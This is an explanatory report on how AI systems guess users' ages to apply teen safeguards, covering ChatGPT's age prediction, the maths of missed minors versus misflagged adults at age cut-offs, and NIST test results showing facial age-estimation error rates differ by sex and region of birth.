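# Demographic bias in inferred user age and its effect on age-gated safety

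## How a guessed age decides which safeguards a user gets

Age-gated safety gives people below a certain age, usually 18, a more protected version of an online service. On a chatbot, the protected version may refuse sexual role play, take more care with talk of self-harm or remind the user to take a break. To apply these safeguards, a company needs to know how old its users are. Anyone can type a false date of birth, and few people want to send a passport to a website, so companies have begun to use software that guesses a person's age from their face, or from what they write and at what hours. The service then treats that person as a minor or an adult based on the guess.

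Such guesses are sometimes wrong, and there is no reason to expect them to be wrong equally often for everybody. If the software mistakes teenagers in one group for adults more often than it does other teenagers, more of that group lose the safeguards meant for minors. Adults mistaken for children can lose access to things they have every right to use. The central question about these systems is therefore who is affected by each kind of error, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

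### Declared, verified, estimated and inferred age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The simplest method is to ask users to declare their age, but they can give a false age about as easily as a true one. A verified age is based on an authoritative record, such as a passport or driver's license. It is much more certain, but the user has to have the document and hand over identifying data.

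Age estimation means guessing a person's age from their body, mainly from a face image or voice. Age inference means guessing it from what they write or from account data such as hours of use, topics, and the age of the account. Both give an estimate with a margin of error, whereas a passport gives a date of birth. Inference can happen without the user doing anything or noticing, because the service already holds the data.

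Writers use these terms inconsistently. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on children's age assurance from 2020 to February 2026. The phrase "age verification" appears in 63 of them, for anything from inspecting a government ID to accepting a click on a box. Their boundary between estimation and inference differs slightly from the one above, because they treat estimation as including the use of touchscreen gestures. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its system "age prediction". The trade publication Biometric Update correctly groups it with YouTube's age inference.

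### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals that the model combines: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a person talks about, so what people discuss, and not only when they log in, can affect which side of the age cutoff the model places them on. Neither text mentions spelling, slang or style, and OpenAI has not explained how much weight each signal carries.

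The predicted age can override the date of birth a user gave, so an account that has had adult settings for months may move to the teen settings when the prediction changes. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer settings by default.

By that rule, visitors who have not logged in should also get the under-18 safeguards, because they have no account history. Koh (2026) is less confident. In *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, an analysis for the Straits Times, Koh treats voluntary registration as a gap that can let minors miss the safeguards, and notes that Google's Gemini also lets people start chatting without an account.

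At first the prediction mainly controlled content. An account the model flagged as possibly under 18 got less gore, fewer risky viral challenges, less material promoting extreme dieting or depicting self-harm, and no sexual or violent role play. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI made these restrictions part of a larger package, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The package applies automatically to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 and to anyone the system estimates to be under 18. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks.

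A user's age classification affects much more than content filtering. Under the new rules, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings with users classified as minors. Homework reminders direct them to a Study Mode that asks guiding questions before it gives answers. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive notifications in some high-risk situations. OpenAI also shows no ads in accounts classified as belonging to minors. An adult misclassified as a minor can confirm their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, with a live selfie or an ID.

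Other large services also restrict users by guessed age. YouTube has done so since 2025, and its system has wrongly flagged "countless" adults' accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyzes user activity for signs that someone is under 18 and disables the accounts it identifies, as Koh describes. An adult mistaken for a minor therefore loses access to some topics and features on ChatGPT, but to the whole account at Anthropic.

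### From evidence to decision

Ma and colleagues divide every age check into four parts. The first is evidence, which the user supplies or the system observes. The second is an evaluator, which may be a model, a clerk or a simple rule. It uses the evidence to produce the third part, a claim about the person's age. The fourth is the decision the service makes using that claim.

A hypothetical 16-year-old girl opened a ChatGPT account last spring and gave a birth year that would make her 19. OpenAI's model uses that false date, how long she has had the account, the hours when she is active and the topics she asks about, perhaps chemistry homework and a novel she is writing, to estimate whether she is probably an adult or may be under 18. Her account keeps its adult settings in the first case and moves into ChatGPT for Teens in the second. She receives an email and a prompt to verify her age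 if the account moves, but otherwise nothing on her screen changes and she has no sign that anyone assessed her.

Dividing the process this way makes it easier to see where a mistake comes from. The girl's false birth date is one of the inputs, so her lie can help produce the claim that should have exposed it. Ma and colleagues point out that a bare claim that someone is over eighteen looks the same whether it came from a passport or a tick-box. They would like claims to include their source, partly so that a person whom a service wrongly refuses has something to contest.

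The framework also shows how little of the chain researchers have measured. Ma and colleagues traced 251 age-assurance processes through the 85 publications. The publications described all four parts of 159 processes; in the rest, the decision was the part most often missing. No publication evaluated the whole chain from evidence to decision. Accuracy, error and fairness came up as a concern in 25 publications, and rights and access in 52. These counts measure what researchers pay attention to, not the quality of the evidence. None of the 85 publications reports how often a system is wrong about a fifteen-year-old, which the review supposes is the first thing a parent would ask.

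### The account and the conversation

ChatGPT predicts age with an account-level classifier, a model that assigns each account to a category, which determines which settings are switched on. A separate language model writes the replies, using the text of the conversation and any instructions the account's settings add. If a user mentions a maths test or a mortgage, the language model may pitch its answer to a child or to an adult without any change in the account's category, so the two models' guesses about the user's age can disagree.

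In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research body within the children's media organization Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Over many days of testing, accounts registered as adult never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The result doesn't show how often this happens to ordinary teenagers, whose accounts have longer and more natural histories.

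A classifier that relies on hours and topics may guess the wrong age for people with unusual hours or interests, and a language model that responds to wording may do so for people who write in a particular way. Auditing one for bias would not find the other's errors. A good guess in the conversation also doesn't make up for a bad one about the account, because features such as the homework reminders come with the account's category.

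### Missed minors and misflagged adults

A missed minor is a person under the age limit whom the system treats as an adult. A misflagged adult is an adult whom the system treats as a minor. Each error has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- missed-minor rate = minors in a group treated as adults ÷ all minors in that group
- misflag rate = adults in a group treated as minors ÷ all adults in that group

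These plain names are clearer than the usual statistical terms, which can have opposite meanings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that estimates age from faces, calls a missed minor a false positive because the "positive" result is that the person is old enough. Someone who thinks of the same software as a detector of minors would call a misflagged adult a false positive. A false-positive rate of 5% could therefore mean that one minor in twenty goes unprotected or that one adult in twenty faces needless restrictions, depending on the definition. Ma and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with the terms "wrongful admission" and "wrongful refusal". Their second term is broader than "misflagged adult", since a service open to 13-year-olds can also wrongly refuse a child of 14. They argue that such a child loses a right, not just a convenience.

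Adults misflagged as minors are easier to notice than minors the system misses. OpenAI notifies people when it moves their account out of the adult version, so misflagged adults usually find out, and some complain. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults stuck with teen settings who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. A missed minor gets no notice and often doesn't want the mistake corrected. Public complaints will therefore make misflagging look like the main problem even where there are more missed minors.

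### What is known about ChatGPT's accuracy

One error rate for ChatGPT's age prediction has become public, through press reports. The system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites the same rate alongside a figure of roughly 100 million under-18 users a week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would be mistaken for adults.

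That total is probably too high. Teenagers who state their real age at sign-up get the protected version whatever the model predicts, so its misses matter only for the rest. Neither article makes clear which minors the 12% covers. The figure also dates from an unspecified time before mid-March 2026, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model. The context was a planned "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which would have made every missed minor a more serious error. OpenAI postponed that mode indefinitely in March.

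A missed-minor rate is hard to judge without the misflag rate, the share of adults wrongly treated as minors, because a service could miss no minors by treating every user as a minor. No misflag rate is public for ChatGPT, which is a serious omission given its scale. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users as of September 2026. If about 100 million of them are minors and 900 million are adults, each percentage point of misflagging affects 9 million adults.

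The January announcement, the help page and the August launch post give no error rates, either overall or by race, sex or dialect, and press accounts of the 12% figure don't break it down either, so there is no basis for saying which groups are misclassified most often. OpenAI has begun to publish evaluations for under-18 users, but these test how its models answer in sensitive cases, such as questions about eating disorders or self-harm, and not whether the right users get those answers.

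Groups can have very different missed-minor rates even when the average is 12%. In a hypothetical case where four-fifths of teenage users belong to a group with a rate of 8% and the remaining fifth to a group with a rate of 28%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 28% = 12%. A teenager in the smaller group would be three and a half times as likely to go unprotected as one in the larger group, but the published figure would be the same as if both groups had a rate of 12%. So far, OpenAI has not released enough information for anyone outside the company to tell these two cases apart.

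## How an error in years turns into unequal protection at a threshold

A gap of a few years between two groups' average estimated ages can make an age cut-off miss far more teenagers in one group than in the other. Suppose a cut-off misses 8% of one group of 16-year-olds. If the software estimates a second group of 16-year-olds to be two and a half years older, on average, than the first, and individual estimates in both groups scatter by about three years, the same cut-off misses 28% of the second group. Because a service makes a yes-or-no decision about each user, the number of estimates on the wrong side of the cut-off matters most, and the average size of the error is a poor guide to that number.

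### Average error, direction and spread

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE). It is the average distance in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction:

MAE = average of |estimated age − true age|

Signed error is estimated age minus true age, so it is positive when the software overestimates a person's age. A group's bias, b, is its average signed error. The group's spread, s, is the standard deviation of its signed errors, which measures how far individual errors typically lie from that average.

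If software estimates that every 16-year-old in one group is 18 and every 16-year-old in another is 14, its mean absolute error is 2 years for both groups. With a cut-off of 18, the service treats everyone in the first group as an adult and everyone in the second as a minor.

Real systems can also have similar MAEs and quite different biases. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested six commercial prototypes for NIST on about 6.2 million visa photographs taken in Mexico. The algorithms from ROC and Unissey had MAEs of 3.8 and 3.9 years, but ROC's overestimated age by 2.6 years on average and Unissey's by 0.9. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that MAE is not an appropriate measure for checking whether someone is over an age limit, because it does not show how many estimates are large overestimates. They add that an overall MAE hides variation by sex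 and ethnicity.

A model with a low MAE can also make many wrong decisions. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes a model with an MAE of 2.94 years and a false-rejection rate of 21.4% at a cut-off of 60. A tolerance band around the cut-off lowered the rate only to 11.0%. The paper argues for judging fairness by decisions as well as MAE, since a gap of 0.3 years between men's and women's MAE does not by itself show who is harmed.

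NIST publishes the standard deviation of the absolute errors, which is not the s used here. When the average signed error, b, is also available, readers can calculate s from s² = MAE² + SD² − b², where SD is NIST's figure. For the visa photographs, this gives an s of about 4.1 years for ROC's algorithm and 5.0 for Unissey's.

### The chance of landing above the cut-off

Assume that a group's errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with its centre at b and a standard deviation of s. Estimates for people of true age a then centre on a + b. If a service treats anyone with an estimate of at least T as an adult, the chance that it treats such a person as an adult is:

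1 − Φ((T − a − b) / s)

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of standard deviations between the group's average estimate and the cut-off. The function Φ (phi) turns that number into the share of a bell curve that lies below the cut-off. Φ is 50% when the cut-off is at the average, 84% when it is one standard deviation higher, 97.7% at two and 99.87% at three. For adults, Φ is the misflag rate. The missed-minor rate is the share of estimates for people under 18 that lies above the cut-off, which is 1 − Φ.

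NIST measures the same quantity directly, without assuming a bell curve. Its report cards, such as *cognitec_001* (2026), give the proportion of people of age x whom an algorithm estimates to be at least y. The formula is still useful because it separates the effects of bias, spread and cut-off, which a measured rate combines.

In a hypothetical example, software estimates the ages of two groups of 16-year-olds. The estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years in both groups, but they average 16 for group A and 18 for group B. If the service treats anyone with an estimated age of 21 or over as an adult, the cut-off is (21 − 16) / 3 = 1.67 standard deviations above group A's average, and the service wrongly treats 4.8% of the group as adults. For group B, the cut-off is (21 − 18) / 3 = 1 standard deviation above the average, and the error rate is 15.9%.

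| Cut-off | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 50% | 25 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 4.8% | 15.9% | 11 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.8 | 7.3 |

The MAEs of these groups would differ by only half a year, at about 2.4 and 2.9 years, but group B's teenagers would be between two and seven times as likely to go unprotected. A group whose ages the software underestimated by two years on average would also have an MAE of 2.9 years, but at a cut-off of 18 the service would miss only 9% of its 16-year-olds, compared with 50% of group B's.

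Raising the cut-off shrinks the gap between the groups' miss rates in percentage points but increases their ratio, so which cut-off looks fairer depends on the measure. Among 100,000 people aged 16 in each group, a cut-off of 18 misses about 25,000 in group A and 50,000 in group B, while a cut-off of 25 misses about 135 and 980. Group B is relatively worse off at 25, but far fewer of its teenagers go unprotected, and the number falls by more in B than in A. The ratio alone would therefore be a bad reason to prefer the lower cut-off.

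NIST's tests support the shrinking gap better than the widening ratio. Hanaoka and colleagues' August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms and gives separate rates for boys and girls aged 14 to 17. Raising the cut-off from 25 to 28 narrowed the gap in percentage points for all but one algorithm but widened the ratio for fewer than half. The likely reason is the shape of the error distribution's tails. Under a bell curve, the share of errors above a given size falls by a larger proportion with each extra year, so a fixed bias makes a larger relative difference at higher cut-offs. If the share falls by the same proportion with each extra year, the ratio stays constant, and if the tails are thicker still, the ratio shrinks. The ratio can also change if errors are more spread out for one group than for the other.

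### The effect on adults

The same two-year overestimate that leaves group B's teenagers less protected makes it easier for its young adults to get full access. For 22-year-olds at a cut-off of 21, the misflag rate is Φ((21 − 22) / 3), or about 37%, in group A and Φ((21 − 24) / 3), or about 16%, in group B.

The formula depends only on T − a − b, so a bias of +2 has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by two years. When the stated cut-off is 21, members of group B in effect face a cut-off of 19. Raising the stated cut-off to 23 for group B would give both groups the same rates, 4.8% for 16-year-olds and 37% for 22-year-olds. A constant bias can therefore be corrected in principle, though whether a service should set different cut-offs for different groups is a separate question.

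Most complaints come from misflagged adults, so in this example they would make group A look disadvantaged, although the more serious loss of protection is among group B's teenagers.

### More spread without any bias

For a third group, C, the software has no bias but a spread of 5 years instead of 3, so its estimates are right on average but less reliable for each person. At a cut-off of 21, the service misses 15.9% of C's 16-year-olds, the same share as in group B. It misflags 42% of C's 22-year-olds, compared with 37% in A and 16% in B. The greater spread therefore harms both teenagers and adults in group C, while B's bias harms only its teenagers.

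The service misses equal shares of 16-year-olds in groups B and C only when the cut-off is 21. At a cut-off of 18, it misses 50% of group B's 16-year-olds and 34% of group C's. At 25, it misses 0.98% of B's and 3.6% of C's. When the cut-off is far from the average estimate, the spread of the estimates matters more than their average. A company that raised its cut-off to 25 and then checked only for bias would overlook the group whose minors it misses most often.

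Changing the cut-off can fix the problem for group B but not for group C. Lowering the missed-minor rate for C's 16-year-olds to group A's 4.8% would require a cut-off of about 24.3, which would misflag 68% of C's 22-year-olds. The estimates for C's teenagers and young adults overlap too much, and only better evidence about each person's age can reduce the overlap.

### The challenge age

Shops that sell alcohol have long left a margin for error when guessing a customer's age. Under a policy known as Challenge 25, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to show proof of age, even though the legal limit may be 18. The higher cut-off, here 25, is called the challenge age. Hanaoka and colleagues call the gap between the challenge age and the legal limit the buffer, and describe seven years as conventional for a limit of 18.

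OpenAI's practice of applying the teen settings when it is unsure of a user's age has a similar purpose, but it inconveniences adults more. A shopper can show an ID card at the till and leave with the bottle, while an adult given the teen version of ChatGPT keeps it until they go through an identity check.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the cut-off for a chosen missed-minor rate. For a rate of 1%, the cut-off must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average estimate, so T = a + b + 2.33s. For 16-year-olds this gives 23 in group A, 25 in group B and almost 28 in group C. Real software has needed bigger buffers. In NIST's 2024 tests, algorithms needed a challenge age between 29 and 33, depending on the algorithm, to get the rate for 17-year-olds below 1%. Newer algorithms do better, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*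 gives 1.7% as the lowest false-positive rate for Challenge 25 in May 2026.

### Ineffectiveness and inconvenience

A challenge age produces a different error rate at every true age, and a 17-year-old is much more likely to pass than a 14-year-old. Hanaoka and colleagues combine these rates into two summaries. *Ineffectiveness* is a weighted average of the missed-minor rates at each age below the limit:

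ineffectiveness = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ × missed-minor rate at age i) / Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, and pᵢ is the probability that a person of that age tries to get past the check. For a limit of 18, NIST assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, with the probability rising exponentially in between. If the age groups from 13 to 17 are equally large, 17-year-olds then account for about 64% of the result and 13-year-olds for about 1%.

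NIST's weights may suit alcohol sales but are a poor fit for a chatbot that estimates the age of every account holder, including 13-year-olds who are not trying to get past an age check. With these weights and a cut-off of 21, ineffectiveness in the worked example is 7.2% for group A and 20.7% for group B. If all five ages count equally, it is 3.5% and 11.5%. NIST calls its weighting ad hoc and expects analysts to replace it.

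*Inconvenience* is the corresponding weighted average for people over the legal limit, based on the share at each age whose estimate falls below the challenge age. NIST weights every age from 18 to 71 equally. It considered discounting adults between the legal limit and the challenge age, who might expect a check, but decided against it because the challenge age exists only to make up for imperfect technology.

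In the 2025 update, an algorithm from Regula Forensics had an ineffectiveness of 2.1% at a challenge age of 22, 0.3% at 25 and 0.1% at 28. Its inconvenience rose from 6.9% to 12.6% and then 19.0%. Most of that inconvenience comes from the buffer. Even a perfect estimator would have an inconvenience of 13% under Challenge 25, because it would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, which covers 7 of the 54 ages. An algorithm can score below 13% only by overestimating the ages of some young adults. One from Viante.AI had an inconvenience of 3.6% at 25, but its ineffectiveness was 12.8%.

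Neither published summary shows inequality between groups, because NIST averages both sexes and six regions of birth with equal weight. The formula can be applied to each group separately, and Hanaoka and colleagues describe how to add sex and region to it. NIST also weights ages equally, but the burden falls mainly on people in their late teens and twenties, so a service with young users would inconvenience a much larger share of its adults than NIST's figures suggest.

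### Where the normal model fails

Hanaoka (2025) points out in *FATE*, a presentation of NIST's results, that errors are not always symmetrical. As an extreme example, suppose that software estimates 90% of a group's 16-year-olds at 15 and the other 10% at 25. The average error is zero and the spread is exactly 3 years, the same as in group A, and the MAE is only 1.8 years. Yet a cut-off of 25 misses 10% of this group, more than seventy times the 0.13% that the formula gives. Anyone auditing a system with a high cut-off therefore has to count the large overestimates directly.

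NIST's data also show less extreme departures from a bell curve. Incode's 2023 algorithm estimated that 4.7% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older. A bell curve matched to that figure and to the algorithm's average error predicts that about 0.8% would be estimated as 28 or older, but NIST measured 1.5%. Some of the excess may come from combining groups with different biases, which thickens the tails of the combined distribution even if each group's errors are normally distributed.

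Bias also changes with age. Many algorithms overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older adults, which compresses the range of estimates. Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm overestimated East Asian women by 5.0 years at age 16 and 0.2 years at 22, and underestimated them by 4.9 years at 30. Its average estimates for 16-year-olds and 22-year-olds were only about one year apart. When compression is this strong, the trade-off between teenagers and adults in the worked example does not hold, because the software both exposes the group's teenagers and misflags many of its adults, and no single cut-off separates them well. Compression is not universal. Incode's algorithm overestimated East African women by 1.3 years at 16 and by 1.8 years at both 22 and 30.

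Compression also makes it unreliable to estimate pass rates from the gap between age and cut-off alone. If bias and spread were the same at every age, 17-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 25 as often as 20-year-olds pass a cut-off of 28, because both are eight years below the cut-off. NIST offers this as a rough rule but recommends measuring the rates instead. The two rates are close for ROC's 2023 algorithm, at 10.3% and 10.0%, but far apart for Neurotechnology's, at 35.3% and 19.1%.

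Rounding can also shift results. People usually give their age in completed years, so someone aged 18 years and 11 months says 18. Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2023), in *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)*, warn that software trained on such ages may underestimate. When estimates are whole numbers, it also matters whether the rule accepts people estimated at exactly the threshold age. Unissey's yes-or-no function accepted only people estimated above 25, which in effect made the cut-off 26. The missed-minor rate for girls aged 14 to 17 was 7.4% under that rule and 12.7% under the usual rule, which accepts people estimated at or above 25.

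The formula also describes a single attempt, and NIST's tests do not cover repeat attempts. If a service allowed three attempts and the errors were independent, the share of 16-year-olds passing at least once at a cut-off of 21 would rise from 4.8% to 14% in group A and from 15.9% to 40% in group B. The real increase would be smaller because part of a person's error persists from photo to photo. For example, all six algorithms in the 2024 tests overestimated the age of the artist Noah Kalina in nearly all of 1,991 self-portraits taken over more than two decades. The estimates still varied considerably from day to day, so retries would help some teenagers pass.

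The software cannot estimate an age from some images. If f is the share of such images in a group, and the service treats the people in them as minors, the missed-minor rate falls to (1 − f) times the formula's value and the misflag rate rises to f + (1 − f) × Φ. Failures are rare for most algorithms, but Jumio's failed on 4.3% of webcam photographs of travellers aged 18 to 24, compared with 0.2% of photographs taken in immigration offices. A failure rate of 4.3% would raise the misflag rate for group A's 22-year-olds from 37% to 40% at a cut-off of 21. An algorithm could also improve its published accuracy by rejecting difficult images, so NIST's 2023 test plan allows for penalties when software processes only good-quality photographs, or only images of women.

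## How accurately faces are aged, by sex, origin and skin tone

Software that estimates age from faces misjudges some groups of teenagers far more often than others, and the groups differ between products. In NIST's May 2024 results, one algorithm judged 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa to be 25 or older, but only 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Another rarely made this mistake with boys but made it with roughly one girl in five.

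The best software has improved since then. NIST's summary compares 17-year-old boys and girls from three regions, six groups in all. For the algorithm with the lowest average missed-minor rate at that age, the gap between its best and worst groups shrank from about 11 percentage points in 2024 to 3 in August 2025. Other algorithms have improved less, and some have become worse for particular groups.

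### The photographs and the groups

Companies submit finished algorithms, and NIST runs them on about 11.5 million photographs that the companies never see. US government agencies took 6.2 million of these for visa applications in Mexico, 2.7 million with webcams at border crossings, 1.5 million as police mugshots and 1.1 million as portraits in immigration offices.

Most of the results by group come from the immigration-office portraits. Staff take these with dedicated lighting against a plain background, and the applicants remove their glasses. The applicants come from more than 100 countries. Hanaoka and colleagues use 34 of these, in six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South East Asia and South Asia.

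Region of birth stands in for ethnicity, which these records do not include. The mugshots have race labels, but NIST considers them unreliable. Country of birth is a guide to ethnicity only where few families have come from other continents, so Hanaoka and colleagues left out countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The regional comparison also omits Latin America, although the visa photographs come from Mexico.

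These gaps matter especially for American services. A Black teenager born in Ohio belongs to none of the six groups, and the error rate for teenagers born in Nigeria or Ghana is at best a rough guide to hers. The regions are also so broad that the data does not distinguish between even large populations within one country, such as the Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo in Nigeria.

### Why NIST does not measure skin tone

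AI researchers often sort faces by skin tone to test software for racial bias, and many use the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists devised the scale to describe how easily skin burns in the sun, and Hanaoka and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure pigmentation accurately. It also depends on a doctor examining the patient. Someone rating skin tone from a photograph usually doesn't know the colour of the light, and camera and screen settings change how dark the skin looks.

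Their main objection is that skin tone is only one of many features that age-estimation software may pick up. Cheekbones, jaws, eyelids, lips and freckles also vary between populations, and a neural network will use whatever helps it predict age. A test that sorted people by skin tone alone could miss an error related to face shape.

This is a reasonable argument against using skin tone as the only measure, but it doesn't show that skin tone has no effect. NIST's decision also means nobody can use its results to check a company's claim to be equally accurate for light and dark skin.

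### The 2024 results for 17-year-olds

The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds in each group whom the six algorithms in NIST's first report estimated to be 25 or older. A service with a Challenge 25 policy would accept these teenagers as adults without further checks.

| Group, aged 17 | Dermalog | Incode | Neurotechnology | ROC | Unissey | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East African girls | 13 | 11 | 39 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
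| West African girls | 7 | 11 | 64 | 22 | 29 | 24 |
| East European girls | 31 | 7 | 12 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| East Asian girls | 14 | 5 | 24 | 17 | 26 | 14 |
| South East Asian girls | 20 | 6 | 21 | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| South Asian girls | 24 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| East African boys | 10 | 2 | 76 | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| West African boys | 9 | 5 | 84 | 11 | 14 | 8 |
| East European boys | 4 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.3 |
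| East Asian boys | 7 | 0.6 | 36 | 12 | 26 | 3.6 |
| South East Asian boys | 10 | 1 | 28 | 11 | 23 | 2 |
| South Asian boys | 12 | 1.7 | 20 | 4 | 15 | 2.1 |

All six algorithms missed East European boys least often, but the group they missed most often varied. For Yoti's algorithm, sex mattered most. It missed 0.3% of East European boys and 8% of West African boys, but between 14% and 24% of the girls, including 19% of those from Eastern Europe. For Neurotechnology's, origin mattered most, and the algorithm missed African boys even more often than African girls.

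Skin tone alone cannot explain these results. Dermalog's algorithm missed 31% of East European girls and 7% of West African girls, while Neurotechnology's missed 12% and 64%. If darker skin always led software to overestimate age, both algorithms would have missed West African girls more often than East European girls.

When Hanaoka and colleagues combined ages 14 to 17, four of the six algorithms missed girls markedly more often than boys. Yoti's had the widest ratio, missing 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys. Neurotechnology's missed boys more often, at 24.8% compared with 17.8% of girls, and Unissey's missed both at nearly the same rate.

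The average size of the error follows a similar pattern. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) repeats NIST's statement that the error was higher for women in every age band, with every algorithm and set of photographs, but NIST's own table has exceptions. Among people aged 51 to 80, Incode's algorithm had slightly larger errors for men in both the mugshots and the immigration portraits. Between 18 and 30, the ages that matter most here, no algorithm was more accurate for women than for men.

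Some of the group figures depend on very few people. The groups of 17-year-olds ranged from 316 West African boys to 1,563 East Asian boys, so a rate of 0.3% represents about one to five boys. Yoti's algorithm missed East European girls about sixty times as often as boys from the same region, but that ratio is unreliable because so few boys were missed. The gap itself is not in doubt, because NIST's margin of error is 4 percentage points for the girls and 0.3 for the boys.

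NIST gives the zero error rate of ROC's algorithm a margin of error of zero, but only because NIST's method repeatedly resamples the same photographs and so can't produce a mistake that the original data lack. An algorithm that makes no mistakes about 316 people could still have a true error rate of almost 1%.

### Young adults at the same cut-off

In NIST's figures for adults aged 18, with a challenge age of 25, Yoti's algorithm misflagged (did not accept) 68% of West African women and 97% of East European men. Neurotechnology's misflagged 15% of West African men and 90% of East European men.

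These 18-year-olds avoid a second check only when the software overestimates their age as 25 or more. Among 18-year-olds, all six algorithms challenged East European men most often, and among 17-year-olds, all six missed East European boys least often. The group best protected as minors is therefore the most inconvenienced as young adults, as the formula in the previous section predicts for a bias in one direction.

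### Poorer photographs

For ages 14 to 17, four of the six 2024 algorithms had a higher missed-minor rate on the webcam photographs from border crossings than on the office portraits. The webcam photographs have lower contrast, and the travellers often look slightly away from the camera. Few people who verify their age online have professional lighting either.

With Incode's algorithm, the rate of missed minors rose from 0.6% in NIST's portraits to 6.5% in the webcam photographs for boys, and from 3.3% to 17.7% for girls, widening the gap from 2.7 to 11.2 percentage points. Unissey's and Neurotechnology's algorithms missed fewer minors in the webcam photographs. A company therefore can't assume that its software's results for boys and girls in NIST's portraits will hold when people use their own cameras.

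The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body quoted in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* (2025), argues that NIST's photographs differ in quality from those in real use and that real results are typically more accurate. This argument has some merit, because NIST's portraits measure only 300 by 300 pixels and a modern phone takes much sharper pictures. But sharpness is only part of quality, and the argument concerns average accuracy, so it is not a reason to expect smaller differences between groups.

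### How the gaps changed by August 2025

The 33 algorithms in NIST's August 2025 update include newer versions from five of the six original developers, so their old and new algorithms can be compared on the same groups and the same kind of photographs. The next table shows how the percentage of 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or older changed between each developer's 2023 algorithm and its latest one in the update.

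| Developer | East African girls | East Asian girls | East European girls | East African boys | East Asian boys | East European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | 13 → 11 | 14 → 29 | 31 → 31 | 10 → 7 | 7 → 5 | 4 → 6 |
| Incode | 11 → 11 | 5 → 7 | 7 → 6 | 2 → 2 | 0.6 → 1.1 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Neurotechnology | 39 → 8 | 24 → 26 | 12 → 14 | 76 → 12 | 36 → 37 | 6 → 6 |
| ROC | 18 → 14 | 17 → 10 | 2 → 0.3 | 7 → 5 | 12 → 4 | 0 → 0.3 |
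| Yoti | 18 → 11 | 14 → 12 | 19 → 5 | 2 → 1.2 | 3.6 → 2.0 | 0.3 → 0.6 |

Neurotechnology's change is the most striking. Its new algorithm missed 12% of East African boys, down from 76%, and 10% of West African boys, down from 84%. Its miss rate for East African girls also fell, from 39% to 8%. The rates for boys from the other four regions barely changed, so East Asian boys, at 37%, became the boys it missed most often.

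Yoti's algorithm improved for girls from all three regions, but far more for East Europeans than for East Asians. Dermalog's error rate for East Asian girls doubled. A new version can help one group and harm another, so an audit of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

Some developers that joined after the first report did much better. Idemia's second algorithm had the lowest missed-minor rate for 17-year-olds, averaging 1.9% across the twelve groups. The best algorithm in 2024, Incode's, averaged 4.7%. In the six groups of NIST's summary, Idemia's rates ranged from zero for East African and East European boys to 3% for girls from the same two regions.

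Most software still does worse on girls than on boys. The text of the August 2025 edition still describes the original six algorithms, but its tables cover 33. For ages 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 missed a larger share of girls than of boys, and 22 missed at least twice as large a share. The exceptions were Daon's algorithm and both of Neurotechnology's. These totals mix ages and regions in proportions that depend on whom the immigration offices photographed, but that mix alone is unlikely to explain a pattern this common.

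The larger number of algorithms also makes a pattern by origin easier to see. Among the six groups in NIST's summary, East African girls had the highest missed-minor rate in 22 of the 33 algorithms. The summary leaves out West African girls, who fared worst in three of the six algorithms in 2024.

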